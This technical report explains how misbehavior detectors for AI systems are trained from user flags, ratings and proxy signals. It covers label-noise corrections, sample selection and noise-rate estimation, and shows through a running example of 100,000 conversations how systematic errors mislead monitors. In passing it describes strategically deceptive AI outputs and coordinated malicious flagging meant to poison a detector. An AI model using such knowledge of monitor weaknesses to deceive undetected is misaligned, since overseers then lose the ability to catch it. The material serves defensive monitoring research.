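# Training Misbehavior Detectors from User Accusations and Proxy Signals

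## User accusations and proxy signals as training labels

A misbehavior detector is a model that scores an AI system's output, or a whole conversation with it, for a particular kind of misbehavior, such as lying to the user or helping with something dangerous. A high score may block the answer, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or add to a count that the developer monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes separate classifiers for unsafe requests and responses as standard for frontier systems. Detectors of dishonesty are at an earlier stage. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a possible method for detecting strategic deception, where a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Developers could use it in safety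 tests, after release, or as part of training.

A detector usually learns from examples, each of which pairs a case (an output or a conversation) with a label, bad or good. Training adjusts the detector until its scores fit the labels. The best labels are slow and expensive to obtain.

### The price of careful review

A trusted label comes from careful expert review, and developers treat it as the truth. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own), three annotators with experience in AI research each reviewed the logs of 200 runs and marked four kinds of misbehavior as present or absent. The majority vote determined each final label.

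In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts spent a total of about 346 hours finding the faulty steps in 289 runs by teams of AI agents. Each expert took about 31 minutes on a long run, which averaged 33 steps, and 14 minutes on a short run of about 8 steps. For *TRAIL* (2025), another collection of annotated agent runs, four extra rounds of checking brought the total to between 110 and 120 minutes per run. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost at $20 an hour, which comes to about $38 per run for *TRAIL* and $9 for a cheaper dataset. That rate is probably low for this work, since the experts hired for *Rethinking Failure Attribution* had at least five years in the field.

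An ordinary chat is shorter than most of these runs, but misbehavior is rare, so reviewers have to read many chats. If one conversation in a hundred is dishonest, a reviewer who spends 14 minutes on each will need about 23 hours to find one example and over 23,000 hours to find a thousand.

AI assistance only partly reduces the human work of annotation. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps and describes purely manual annotation at that scale as "prohibitively expensive". A language model drafted the annotations, but two people still reviewed each complete run and decided every label.

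Even with all this effort, expert labels can be uncertain. In and colleagues' three experts all agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them blamed for a failure. Those labels concern failed tasks, and dishonesty may well be harder to judge, because whether a system was strategically deceptive depends on what it believed and wanted. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that deceives inside a fictional scenario, where it may be deceiving someone or may just be playing the part that the prompt set up. Trusted labels are the best available substitute for the truth, but experts can dispute them in borderline cases.

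### Where the cheap labels come from

Users, critics and simple programs produce labels in far larger numbers, at almost no cost to the developer.

- **User flags.** A user marks an answer as dishonest or harmful; in ChatGPT, OpenAI puts this behind the thumbs-down button, under "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern", and also offers a web form.
- **Ratings.** A plain thumbs-down records displeasure without a reason, so it covers lies along with dull, slow or unwelcome answers.
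- **Public complaints.** A user posts a screenshot or an account of what the system did, and other people may repeat the accusation without having seen the conversation.
- **Automatic rules.** A short program or prompt votes for a label when it finds, say, a certain keyword or a stock phrase of refusal, and abstains otherwise.
- **Reactions.** Software records something that tends to accompany misbehavior, such as a user's souring mood, although the user has accused nobody of anything.

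Rules and reactions are proxy signals: things that are easy to record and that tend to go along with misbehavior without being misbehavior themselves.

Companies keep this material, and their terms allow them to train on some of it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. Anthropic does not specify whether users or automatic systems raise those flags. It also stores the entire conversation with a thumbs rating for up to five years, and may use ratings in training. OpenAI likewise attaches a rating to the entire conversation, and accepts ratings even from users who have opted out of training. Because ratings are attached to entire conversations, a thumbs-down on the ninth answer can become a label on all nine, and a detector trained on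 whole conversations must learn to identify which part annoyed the user.

### One hundred thousand conversations

Suppose an AI system holds 100,000 conversations and is dishonest in 1,000 of them. Users flag 20% of the dishonest conversations and 0.5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |
| Total | 695 | 99,305 | 100,000 |

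The rows show each conversation's true label, and the columns show its noisy label, which may be wrong. The 495 flags on honest conversations are false alarms, and the 800 dishonest conversations without a flag are misses.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, here 200 out of 695, or 29%. Recall is the share of truly bad cases that are flagged, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The recall of flags is also called the reporting rate. Both ratios also apply to a finished detector, with its alarms in place of the flags.

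Users in this example wrongly accuse the system in only one honest conversation out of 200, and they are 40 times as likely to flag a dishonest conversation as an honest one. Precision is still poor, because honest conversations outnumber dishonest ones by 99 to 1, so even this low rate of false alarms produces more false flags than correct ones. This problem is not visible in the overall error rate. Only 1,295 of the 100,000 labels are wrong, or 1.3%, whereas Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite rates between 8.0% and 38.5% for real-world datasets. Yet a program that called every conversation honest would make just 1,000 errors, fewer than the users do, while detecting no dishonesty at all.

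A detector outputs a score, so its precision and recall depend on the threshold the developer chooses. AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The flags themselves, treated as a two-level score, have an AUC of about 0.60. In 19.9% of random pairs of one dishonest and one honest conversation, only the dishonest one is flagged, and 79.7% of pairs are ties.

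AUC doesn't depend on how rare misbehavior is, so a detector can have a good AUC and poor precision. For example, if 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are dishonest, a yes-or-no detector that catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 honest ones has an AUC of 0.875. Its precision is only 14%, because 4,950 of the 5,750 conversations it flags are honest.

Noisy labels also distort measurements of a detector's performance. A perfect detector would raise an alarm on exactly the 1,000 dishonest conversations, but only 200 of those were flagged. A developer who graded it against the flags would therefore measure its precision as 20% (200 of 1,000 alarms) and its recall as 29% (200 of 695 flagged conversations).

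### What training on flags estimates

Ordinary training rewards a detector for predicting the labels it receives. Take all the conversations that the detector cannot tell apart, and let a fraction q of them carry a flag. If the detector gives each of them the score p, its average penalty under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training, is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the detector outputs the share of such conversations that users flagged, regardless of what share was dishonest. In *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, Olmin and Lindsten (2021) state more generally that, with cross-entropy and similar losses, noisy labels shift the training target from the probability of the true label to the probability of the noisy one. Here, the detector estimates P(flag | case) rather than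 P(dishonest | case).

The two quantities have a simple relation, which Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove for label errors of a very general kind. Write r for the reporting rate and f for the rate of false flags on honest cases. Then

P(flag | case) = r × P(dishonest | case) + f × (1 − P(dishonest | case)).

With r = 0.20 and f = 0.005, a conversation that is certainly dishonest gets a score of 0.20, one with a 50% chance of being dishonest gets about 0.10, and one that is certainly honest gets 0.005. If a developer read these scores as probabilities of dishonesty and set the alarm threshold at 50%, the alarm would never go off.

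For the labels to carry any information about a case, Menon and colleagues need users to flag dishonest cases more often than honest ones. Equivalently, the chance of a miss and the chance of a false alarm must add up to less than 1. In the example, they add up to 0.805.

If r and f are the same for every case, the damage is mild, because a higher chance of dishonesty always means a higher score, and anyone who knows the two rates can solve the equation for the chance of dishonesty. If the rates differ from case to case, the score mixes how dishonest a conversation is with how readily people complain about conversations of that sort. This analysis assumes a flexible detector with plenty of data. Having less data adds another risk, because neural networks can also memorize individual wrong labels, as Song and colleagues point out.

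### Four kinds of label error

A label error is random if its probability depends at most on whether the conversation is actually honest or dishonest, as when a user means to tap thumbs-up and hits the neighboring button. This is called class-conditional noise. Random errors can be frequent, and they can be more common in one class than the other. The flags in the example miss 80% of dishonest conversations and wrongly mark 0.5% of honest ones. These errors are random as long as every dishonest conversation has the same 20% chance of being flagged and every honest one has the same 0.5% chance.

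Suppose a user asks whether a tax deduction applies, is correctly told that it does not, and reports the answer as a lie. Many users dislike bad news, so such flags accumulate on true but unwelcome answers. This error is systematic because its probability depends on the content of the case or on who is involved. Menon and colleagues define it by making the probability of a wrong label depend on the case itself, which the literature calls instance-dependent noise. The totals in the table don't show which kind of error is present, since 200 correct flags could be one in five of every sort of lie, or all of the clumsy lies and none of the subtle ones.

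Malicious flags come from people who want the label to be wrong. Members of an online forum might agree to report every accurate answer about a politician they support, hoping the system will stop giving such answers. Song and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call a label-flipping attack. Malicious flags usually depend on content, as systematic errors do, but the people behind them can study the developer's response and change their targets.

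Missing flags are the most common error in the example, with 800 of them against 495 false flags. A user may notice that the assistant invented a quotation and close the window without reporting it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the branch of machine learning that deals with this situation, and gives medical records as one example. A record lists only the diseases a doctor has diagnosed, and a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may still have it, because many cases go undetected and some patients never see a doctor. Likewise, a conversation without a flag may be honest, or it may be dishonest and unreported. The standard version of the problem assumes that every positive label is correct. User flags are a harder case because only 29% of them are correct in the example.

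An absent flag is therefore only weak evidence that a conversation is honest. In the example, a flag raises the chance of dishonesty from 1% to 29%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 0.81%, because 800 of the 99,305 unflagged conversations are dishonest. Ordinary training nevertheless labels all 99,305 as "good", which teaches the detector to give low scores to the 800 dishonest ones.

Those 800 are unlikely to be a fair sample of all the lies, either. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that the labeled cases in this kind of data are often the more obvious ones. The bias may be especially strong for lies, because a user who has been fooled has no reason to complain.

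## Theory: correcting for random label errors

Suppose for now that the label errors in the running example are random. Then the miss rate a (1 minus the reporting rate, or 0.8) and the false-flag rate b on honest conversations (0.005) describe them completely. With enough data, a developer who knows both rates can train the same detector that true labels would have produced. For some purposes, the developer doesn't need to know them.

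### Moving the threshold

Written with a and b, the earlier relation between flags and dishonesty simplifies to

P(flag | case) = (1 − a − b) × P(bad | case) + b.

In the example this is 0.195 × P(bad | case) + 0.005. Since no score exceeds 0.2, an alarm threshold of 0.5 catches nothing.

The simplest remedy is to move the threshold. A conversation with a 50% chance of being dishonest has a 0.195 × 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.1025 chance of being flagged, so a threshold of 0.1025 on the probability of a flag gives the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5 on the true probability of dishonesty. To review every conversation with at least a 10% chance of dishonesty, a developer can set the threshold at 0.0245.

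The same shift can be made during training. With this example's rates, the method of Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, weights errors on flagged cases by 1 − 0.1025 = 0.8975 and errors on unflagged cases by 0.1025. Among conversations with an even chance of being dishonest, about one in ten carries a flag, and these weights make that one count as much as the nine or so without flags. They prove that the weighted error rate on the noisy labels equals a constant plus (1 − a − b)/2 times the ordinary error rate on the true labels, so a detector that minimizes one also minimizes the other.

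### Why the ranking survives

When label errors are random, sorting conversations by their chance of a flag gives the same order as sorting them by their chance of dishonesty. So a developer who only wants to send the most suspicious conversations to reviewers can train on raw flags and ignore both error rates.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove the corresponding result for AUC. Their formula uses the share of flagged cases that are really good (495 of 695, or 0.712) and the share of unflagged cases that are really bad (800 of 99,305, or 0.008):

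AUC against flags = (1 − 0.712 − 0.008) × true AUC + (0.712 + 0.008)/2 = 0.28 × true AUC + 0.36.

A perfect detector therefore gets an AUC of only about 0.64 when the developer grades it against flags. The yes-or-no detector from the earlier example, with a true AUC of 0.875, gets about 0.605, and guessing still gets 0.5. The better detector always scores higher, but the gap between these two detectors shrinks from 0.125 to 0.035, so it takes much more data to tell which detector is better.

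Menon and colleagues also tested this by flipping labels on standard datasets. On one, spambase, flipping 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones lowered AUC on correctly labeled test cases only from 97.5% to 95.1%. Their theory requires a model flexible enough to represent the flag probabilities, and its guarantee weakens as the errors become more frequent.

Balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, has the same immunity, and Menon and colleagues show that essentially no other measure of yes-or-no decisions does. To use the ordinary error rate, the developer generally needs to know something about a and b.

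### A loss that is right on average

A ranking cannot tell a developer whether the top conversation has a 90% chance of being dishonest or a 9% chance. One way to train for true probabilities is to change the loss, the penalty that training tries to minimize. Write ℓ(bad) for the penalty the detector would receive if the conversation were labeled bad, and ℓ(good) for the penalty if it were labeled good. Natarajan and colleagues replace them with

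L(flag) = [(1 − b) ℓ(bad) − a ℓ(good)] / (1 − a − b)

L(no flag) = [(1 − a) ℓ(good) − b ℓ(bad)] / (1 − a − b).

The average of these penalties over the random flags equals the penalty under the true label. The proof takes two lines:

- Bad case: (1 − a) L(flag) + a L(no flag) = [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] ℓ(bad) / (1 − a − b) = ℓ(bad).
- Good case: b L(flag) + (1 − b) L(no flag) = [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] ℓ(good) / (1 − a − b) = ℓ(good).

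The ℓ(good) terms cancel in the first line and the ℓ(bad) terms in the second, and (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab equals 1 − a − b.

With the example's rates, a flagged conversation gets a loss of 5.10 × ℓ(bad) − 4.10 × ℓ(good), and an unflagged one gets 1.026 × ℓ(good) − 0.026 × ℓ(bad). The large weight on each flag makes up for the four out of five lies that nobody reported. On average, the negative terms cancel the penalties that wrong labels would otherwise add.

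The corrected penalty is right only on average, and individual penalties vary a great deal. For example, if the detector gives a dishonest conversation only a 10% chance of being bad, the cross-entropy penalty with the true label is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The corrected penalty is 11.3 if a user flagged the conversation and 0.05 if nobody did. Its mean is still 2.30, but its standard deviation is 4.5, nearly twice the mean. Estimating the mean to within 10% would take nearly 400 such conversations, whereas one would be enough with true labels.

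The general guarantee from Natarajan and colleagues also implies that correcting for label errors takes more data. The term in their bound that reflects the detector's flexibility grows by a factor of (1 + |a − b|)/(1 − a − b), which is 9.2 in the example. For the linear detectors they consider, that term shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting the factor takes about 85 times as much data. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual increase may be smaller. However, their experiments show that accuracy can drop sharply on small datasets. On a heart-disease dataset with 270 cases, accuracy with the corrected loss was 83% when 20% of the labels in each class were wrong and 57% when 40% were.

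Negative weights cause another problem for neural networks. As the detector's predicted probability that a flagged conversation is bad approaches 1, ℓ(good) goes to infinity, and the corrected penalty goes to minus infinity. A network that can memorize individual flags can therefore lower its loss without limit while learning nothing about dishonesty.

### Correcting the prediction instead

Forward correction avoids the negative weights. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, start from a transition matrix, a table of the chance that each true class ends up with each label:

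| True class | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Honest | 0.005 | 0.995 |

Multiplying the vector of penalties by the inverse of this matrix gives Natarajan and colleagues' loss, which Patrini and colleagues call backward correction. Forward correction instead multiplies the detector's predictions by the matrix. If the detector assigns probability p to a conversation being dishonest, the developer computes the implied chance of a flag, 0.195p + 0.005, and trains the detector so that this number matches the flags. After training, the developer uses p directly. With unlimited data and a flexible detector, the p that best fits the flags is the true probability of dishonesty.

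The penalties are now bounded. If the detector assigns zero probability of dishonesty to a conversation that a user flagged, the loss is −log 0.005, or 5.3, whereas ordinary cross-entropy would give an infinite loss. If it assigns a probability of 1 to a conversation that nobody flagged, the loss is only 0.22, because most dishonest conversations go unflagged.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They flipped 40% of the labels in one class and 5% in the other. With ordinary training, this reduced the accuracy of a simple word-based model from 86.7% to 58.1%. With the true matrix, forward correction raised it to 80.9% and backward correction to 82.1%. In their image experiments, forward correction usually did better.

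Forward correction also has a weakness. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) point out in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* that it may not help a network that can memorize its whole training set. In the running example, the penalty on a single conversation is lowest at p = 1 if it was flagged and at p = 0 if it wasn't. A network that fits every conversation separately will therefore reproduce the flags. The correction works when the detector has to give similar conversations similar scores, so that it fits the rate of flags among them rather than each flag.

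### Losses that do not use the noise rates

Other researchers looked for losses that tolerate wrong labels even when a and b are unknown. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) studies symmetric losses, for which the penalties over all possible labels add up to a constant C. Mean absolute error (MAE) is symmetric because, if the detector gives a case probability p of being bad, the penalty is 1 − p under the label "bad" and p under "good", and these always sum to 1.

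Suppose every label, in both classes, has the same chance e of being wrong. The expected penalty is then

(1 − e) × ℓ(true) + e × (C − ℓ(true)) = (1 − 2e) × ℓ(true) + eC.

Suppose random errors flip each label with the same probability e, below one half, and the detector's penalties for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. The expected penalty on noisy labels is then a positive multiple of the true penalty plus a constant, so the best detector on noisy labels is also the best on true ones. This guarantee does not cover cross-entropy, because its two penalties do not have a constant sum.

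However, error rates in user flags differ greatly between classes. For such errors, Ghosh and colleagues require that each class be labeled correctly more often than it is given any particular wrong label, and that some detector could reach zero loss on the true labels. The example breaks the first condition because dishonest conversations are flagged only 20% of the time. If a fraction s of similar conversations carry flags, their average MAE penalty is s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, which is lowest at p = 0 whenever s is below one half. Since s never exceeds 0.2, the best detector under this loss calls every conversation honest.

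Newer losses relax the symmetry requirement, but they still need the true class to be the most likely label for every case. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) has this requirement, which is easy to satisfy with many classes. With ten classes and 80% of labels wrong, the true class still gets 20% of the labels, while each wrong class averages about 9%. With two classes and the same error rate, every missed case of misbehavior is labeled "good", and these wrong labels outnumber the correct ones.

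Training the detector to rank conversations avoids the problem. A developer can pair flagged conversations with unflagged ones and penalize the detector when it scores the unflagged one higher. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves that, if the penalty on such pairs is symmetric, training on corrupted labels has the same best solution as training on clean ones. The developer doesn't need to know the noise rates, even when they differ between the two classes, but the detector produces a ranking, not probabilities.

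MAE is also slow to train. Cross-entropy multiplies the influence of each example by 1/p, where p is now the probability the detector gives to that example's label. It therefore concentrates on examples whose labels the detector gives a low probability, which is useful if those labels are right but harmful if they are wrong. MAE weights all examples equally because it lacks this multiplier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Zhang and Sabuncu found that MAE reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes over correctly labeled data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven passes.

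Their compromise is the generalized cross-entropy loss,

L = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy approaches ordinary cross-entropy, −log p, as q approaches 0, and equals MAE at q = 1. It multiplies an example's influence by p^(q−1). If the detector gives a label a 1% chance, the multiplier is 100 for cross-entropy, 1 for MAE, and about 4 for generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7.

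The compromise does not fix the scores in the running example. If a fraction s of similar conversations are flagged, minimizing their average penalty gives odds of (s/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − q)). With q = 0.7, a certainly dishonest conversation gets a score of about 0.01, compared with 0.2 under cross-entropy. The scores are still in the correct order, but they are pushed toward zero because the loss treats the less common label as more likely to be mistaken. That assumption is often wrong when misbehavior is rare and has a low reporting rate.

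### A limit for linear detectors

The guarantees for ranking and thresholds assume a flexible detector. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that random label errors can cause severe failures without that flexibility. Boosting combines many simple rules into a weighted vote. AdaBoost and several other popular versions choose the weights by minimizing a convex penalty, which keeps growing as the vote becomes more confidently wrong. For any such penalty, and any rate of random label flips between 0 and one half, Long and Servedio construct a tiny dataset that the method classifies perfectly when trained on clean labels but gets half wrong when trained with label flips at that rate.

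The dataset has two features and four examples, all of which are positive:

- One example sits at (1, 0), where the first feature gives a strong signal.
- Two identical examples sit at (g, −g), where g is a small number.
- One example sits at (g, 5g).

A rule that uses only the first feature classifies all four correctly. However, random flips sometimes make the label at (1, 0) negative, and a confident rule then incurs a very large penalty. To limit that penalty, the method puts less weight on the first feature. The example at (g, 5g) pulls enough weight toward the second feature that the two examples at (g, −g) are misclassified. Stopping training early or limiting the total weight doesn't help.

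Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, trace the failure to the linear form of the detector rather than to the loss or the training algorithm. Long and Servedio themselves mention boosting methods that build branching programs instead and tolerate random noise. This failure matters for monitoring because a detector that takes little compute is often a weighted sum of features trained with logistic loss, which belongs to the same family of penalties. The dataset is contrived, so such a detector may do fine in practice, but random label errors can't be assumed harmless to it.

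### Dropping and relabeling suspect examples

Instead of correcting the loss, a developer can try to find the wrong labels. Sample selection flags examples with a high loss early in training as suspect, because neural networks fit correct labels faster than wrong ones. In co-teaching, which *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats as a representative method, two networks train at once and each passes its low-loss examples to the other. DivideMix fits two bell curves to the losses and marks the high-loss group as noisy. Such methods can then treat the suspect examples as unlabeled and use the model to relabel them. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that both co-teaching and DivideMix depend on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones.

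Rare misbehavior can break that assumption. Suppose a detector can tell every dishonest conversation from every honest one, and has learned the correct flag probabilities of 0.2 and 0.005. The losses are then as follows:

| Group | Conversations | Is the label right? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, flagged | 495 | No | 5.30 |
| Dishonest, flagged | 200 | Yes | 1.61 |
| Dishonest, not flagged | 800 | No | 0.22 |
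| Honest, not flagged | 98,505 | Yes | 0.005 |

The developer knows that 1,295 labels are wrong and drops the 1,295 examples with the highest loss. That removes all 495 false flags, but also all 200 correct flags and 600 of the unreported lies. The remaining data contain no flagged conversations, so a detector trained on them learns to classify every conversation as honest. The truncated version of Zhang and Sabuncu's loss, which ignores any example whose label gets a probability below a cutoff, has the same effect here, because at their cutoff of 0.5 it would ignore every flag.

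Selecting within each label separately works much better. Among the 695 flagged conversations, the 495 with the highest loss are exactly the false flags.

Confident learning incorporates this kind of separation. A model first predicts a label for each example without having trained on that example. In the standard method, the threshold for a class is the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labeled with it. If the model gives an example a probability above the threshold for a class other than its label, the method counts the label as a probable error, and the developer can remove or relabel the example. In the idealized example, the threshold for "bad" is only 0.061 because most flags are false. The 800 unreported lies score 0.2, which is above the threshold, and confident learning identifies all the wrong labels.

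Real detectors don't separate the classes so cleanly, and the problem is worst for rare kinds of dishonesty. Suppose ten of the 1,000 lies are of an unusual kind and users flag two of them. Two examples may be too few for the detector to learn the pattern, in which case it gives these conversations the same 0.005 as honest ones. The two correct flags then look exactly like false flags, so selection drops them and confident learning reverses them. The next round of training has even less evidence of that kind of lie. Loss correction at least keeps the two flags in the data with their full weight. *Leveraging Dissimilarity Invariance as a Robust Anchor for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) criticizes selection methods more generally for discarding a very large number of examples.

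### Estimating the noise rates

Moving the threshold or correcting the loss requires a and b, which a developer rarely knows. Surprisingly, both can be read off a detector trained only on flags, if some conversations are certainly dishonest and some are certainly honest. The highest possible score is then 1 − a and the lowest is b. In the example these are 0.2 and 0.005, which give a miss rate of 0.8 and a false-flag rate of 0.005. Menon and colleagues show that the true share of bad cases follows as well:

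(share flagged − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) = (0.00695 − 0.005) / 0.195 = 1%.

So in principle a developer could learn from user flags alone, without reviewing a single conversation, how many conversations are dishonest.

In practice, this depends on the most extreme scores, which are the least reliable. If the lowest score were 0.006 instead of 0.005, the estimated share of dishonest conversations would fall by half, to 0.5%. A detector that is too simple can also produce extreme scores that have nothing to do with the noise. Researchers therefore often replace the maximum with a high percentile. Patrini and colleagues used the 97th in most of their experiments, but that would fail badly for rare misbehavior. If only 1% of conversations are dishonest, the conversation at the 97th percentile is honest and scores 0.005, so the developer would wrongly conclude that users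 flag lies no more often than honest answers.

Correction can fail when the matrix is estimated inaccurately. In Patrini and colleagues' film-review test, forward correction reached 80.9% accuracy with the true matrix and 73.0% with an estimated one. With a more complex language model, the results were almost equal, at 84.7% and 84.2%. On CIFAR-100, where they moved 60% of the labels to a similar class, correction with the true matrix reached 68.4%, which matches training on clean labels. Correction with the estimated matrix reached only 15.9%, slightly worse than the 17.1% without correction.

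Natarajan and colleagues were more optimistic. They deliberately misstated the noise rates by up to 0.4 on six small datasets, and accuracy mostly stayed close to what it was with the correct rates. But the true rates were the same for both classes, and neither class was nearly as rare as dishonesty is in the example.

With flags, it is safer to underestimate the reporting rate than to overestimate it. The correct alarm threshold is (1 − a + b)/2. If users report 20% of lies, a developer who believes they report 40% will set the threshold at 0.2025, which no score reaches, so the detector never raises an alarm. A developer who believes they report only 10% will set it at 0.0525, and the detector will raise an alarm whenever the chance of dishonesty exceeds 24%. That means more false alarms, but reviewers will notice them, whereas a lack of alarms is easy to mistake for good behavior. Neither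 error changes the ranking.

A small audit with trusted labels can measure the error rates directly, but one pair of rates is enough only if the errors are random. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) formulates loss correction with a transition matrix that can differ for every case, and two extreme scores are not enough to estimate all of those matrices.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

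In recent work, neither loss correction nor sample selection is clearly better. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) examines why correction, which has the better theory, has not outperformed selection in experiments. It compares the two under ideal conditions, where correction gets the true transition matrix and selection gets a perfect list of the correctly labeled examples. As the number of noisy labels per example rises from one to ten, correction steadily gets closer to selection in accuracy. Correction also gives more trustworthy probabilities at every number of labels. The paper attributes the remaining accuracy gap partly to information that the noise has irreversibly destroyed.

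That finding is discouraging for private chats, where usually only one person can flag a conversation. It is more favorable for public posts, which many people see. The paper also reports that simple regularization, which discourages a network from fitting individual labels, makes forward correction competitive with leading selection methods. This supports Zhang and Sabuncu's diagnosis that memorization is the main weakness of forward correction. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) surveys other recent variants, which change the corrected loss near the boundary of the probability range or improve the features the network learns.

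Robust losses are still attractive because they take little compute and need no estimate of the noise. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, show how to make any loss symmetric by subtracting its average over all classes. Two new losses built this way address MAE's slow training and are competitive with earlier robust losses on standard image benchmarks. They have the same guarantee as other symmetric losses, which does not cover a class that users miss 80% of the time. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) adds that noise-tolerant losses tend to underperform in real-world settings when many labels are wrong.

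When the developer has a decent estimate of the reporting rate, forward correction with regularization is probably the best starting point for flags like those in the example. Without that estimate, it is safer to train for ranking and let reviewers work down the ranked list.

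## Theory: systematic errors and missing flags

Every correction so far relied on users flagging all lies at one rate and all honest conversations at another. Suppose instead that the 100,000 conversations in the running example fall into four kinds, and that users flag each kind at a different rate.

| Kind | Conversations | Flags | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious lies | 200 | 170 | 85% |
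| Honest but unwelcome refusals | 3,000 | 450 | 15% |
| Convincing lies | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |
| Other honest conversations | 96,000 | 45 | 0.047% |

A refusal here is an answer in which the assistant truthfully says that it can't or won't help. The rates are invented; real ones come from platform records, discussed later. The totals are unchanged, so the overall miss rate is still 0.8 and the overall false-flag rate is still 0.005.

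A detector that learns these flags perfectly scores each conversation by the probability that its kind gets flagged, so it ranks honest refusals above convincing lies. Reviewers who work down its list will find 200 lies, then read 3,000 refusals before reaching the first convincing lie. At 14 minutes each, the refusals alone take 700 hours to read.

### Why thresholds and corrections fail

Moving the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to catch the convincing lies also catches the refusals.

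| Alarm threshold | Alarms | Lies caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 0.1025 | 3,200 | 200 | 6% |
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% |

The middle row uses the threshold that was correct for random errors with these totals, and it gives the worst results of the three. The lowest threshold is tolerable here only because the example has one kind of unwelcome honest answer. Any other kind of honest answer that users flagged more than 2% of the time would add to the false alarms.

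Correcting the scores with the overall error rates fails for a similar reason. The correction subtracts 0.005 from every score and divides by 0.195, which cannot change their order. It gives refusals a 74% chance of being dishonest, convincing lies 17%, and obvious lies 433%. A probability above 100% is a visible sign of error. Forward correction removes that sign by keeping the estimates between 0 and 1, but it still gives refusals 74% and convincing lies 17%.

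A developer who estimates the error rates from the extreme scores gets a more misleading result. The highest score is 0.85, so the developer concludes that users report 85% of lies, when they report 20%. The developer then estimates that there are 763 lies, which is not far from the true 1,000, but 528 of those 763 are refusals.

Grading detectors against flags can also rank them wrongly. The perfect learner of flags gets an AUC of 0.957 against flags, while a yes-or-no detector that marks exactly the 1,000 lies gets only 0.64. With random errors, the truly better detector always scored higher, but here the detector that reproduces the users' bias scores higher. Its true AUC is also high, at 0.976, because refusals are only 3% of honest conversations and so have little effect on AUC.

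*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) shows how to correct such measurements using the shares of good and bad cases, even when some positive labels are false. If the developer inverts the AUC formula for random errors here, they get a "true" AUC of 2.1, which is impossible. With random errors and these totals, no detector could score above 0.64 against flags, because nothing in a conversation predicts a random error. A higher score is therefore evidence of systematic errors. But the developer can't calculate that ceiling without knowing how many lies there are, and so could mistake a score of 0.957 for success.

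### When the ranking survives

If every conversation is certainly honest or certainly dishonest, the perfect learner ranks all lies above all honest answers as long as users flag every kind of lie more often than any kind of honest answer. The rates can otherwise differ widely. For example, if users had flagged only 3% of refusals, the perfect learner would have put all 1,000 lies first, even though users flag obvious lies 23 times as often as convincing ones.

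Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2018), in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, treat the general problem, where the content may leave real doubt about the truth. Let a(x) and b(x) be the miss rate and the false-flag rate for a particular case x. The chance that x is dishonest exceeds a level t exactly when its chance of a flag exceeds

(1 − a(x) − b(x)) × t + b(x).

The correct threshold thus differs from case to case, and a developer would need both rates for each case to set it.

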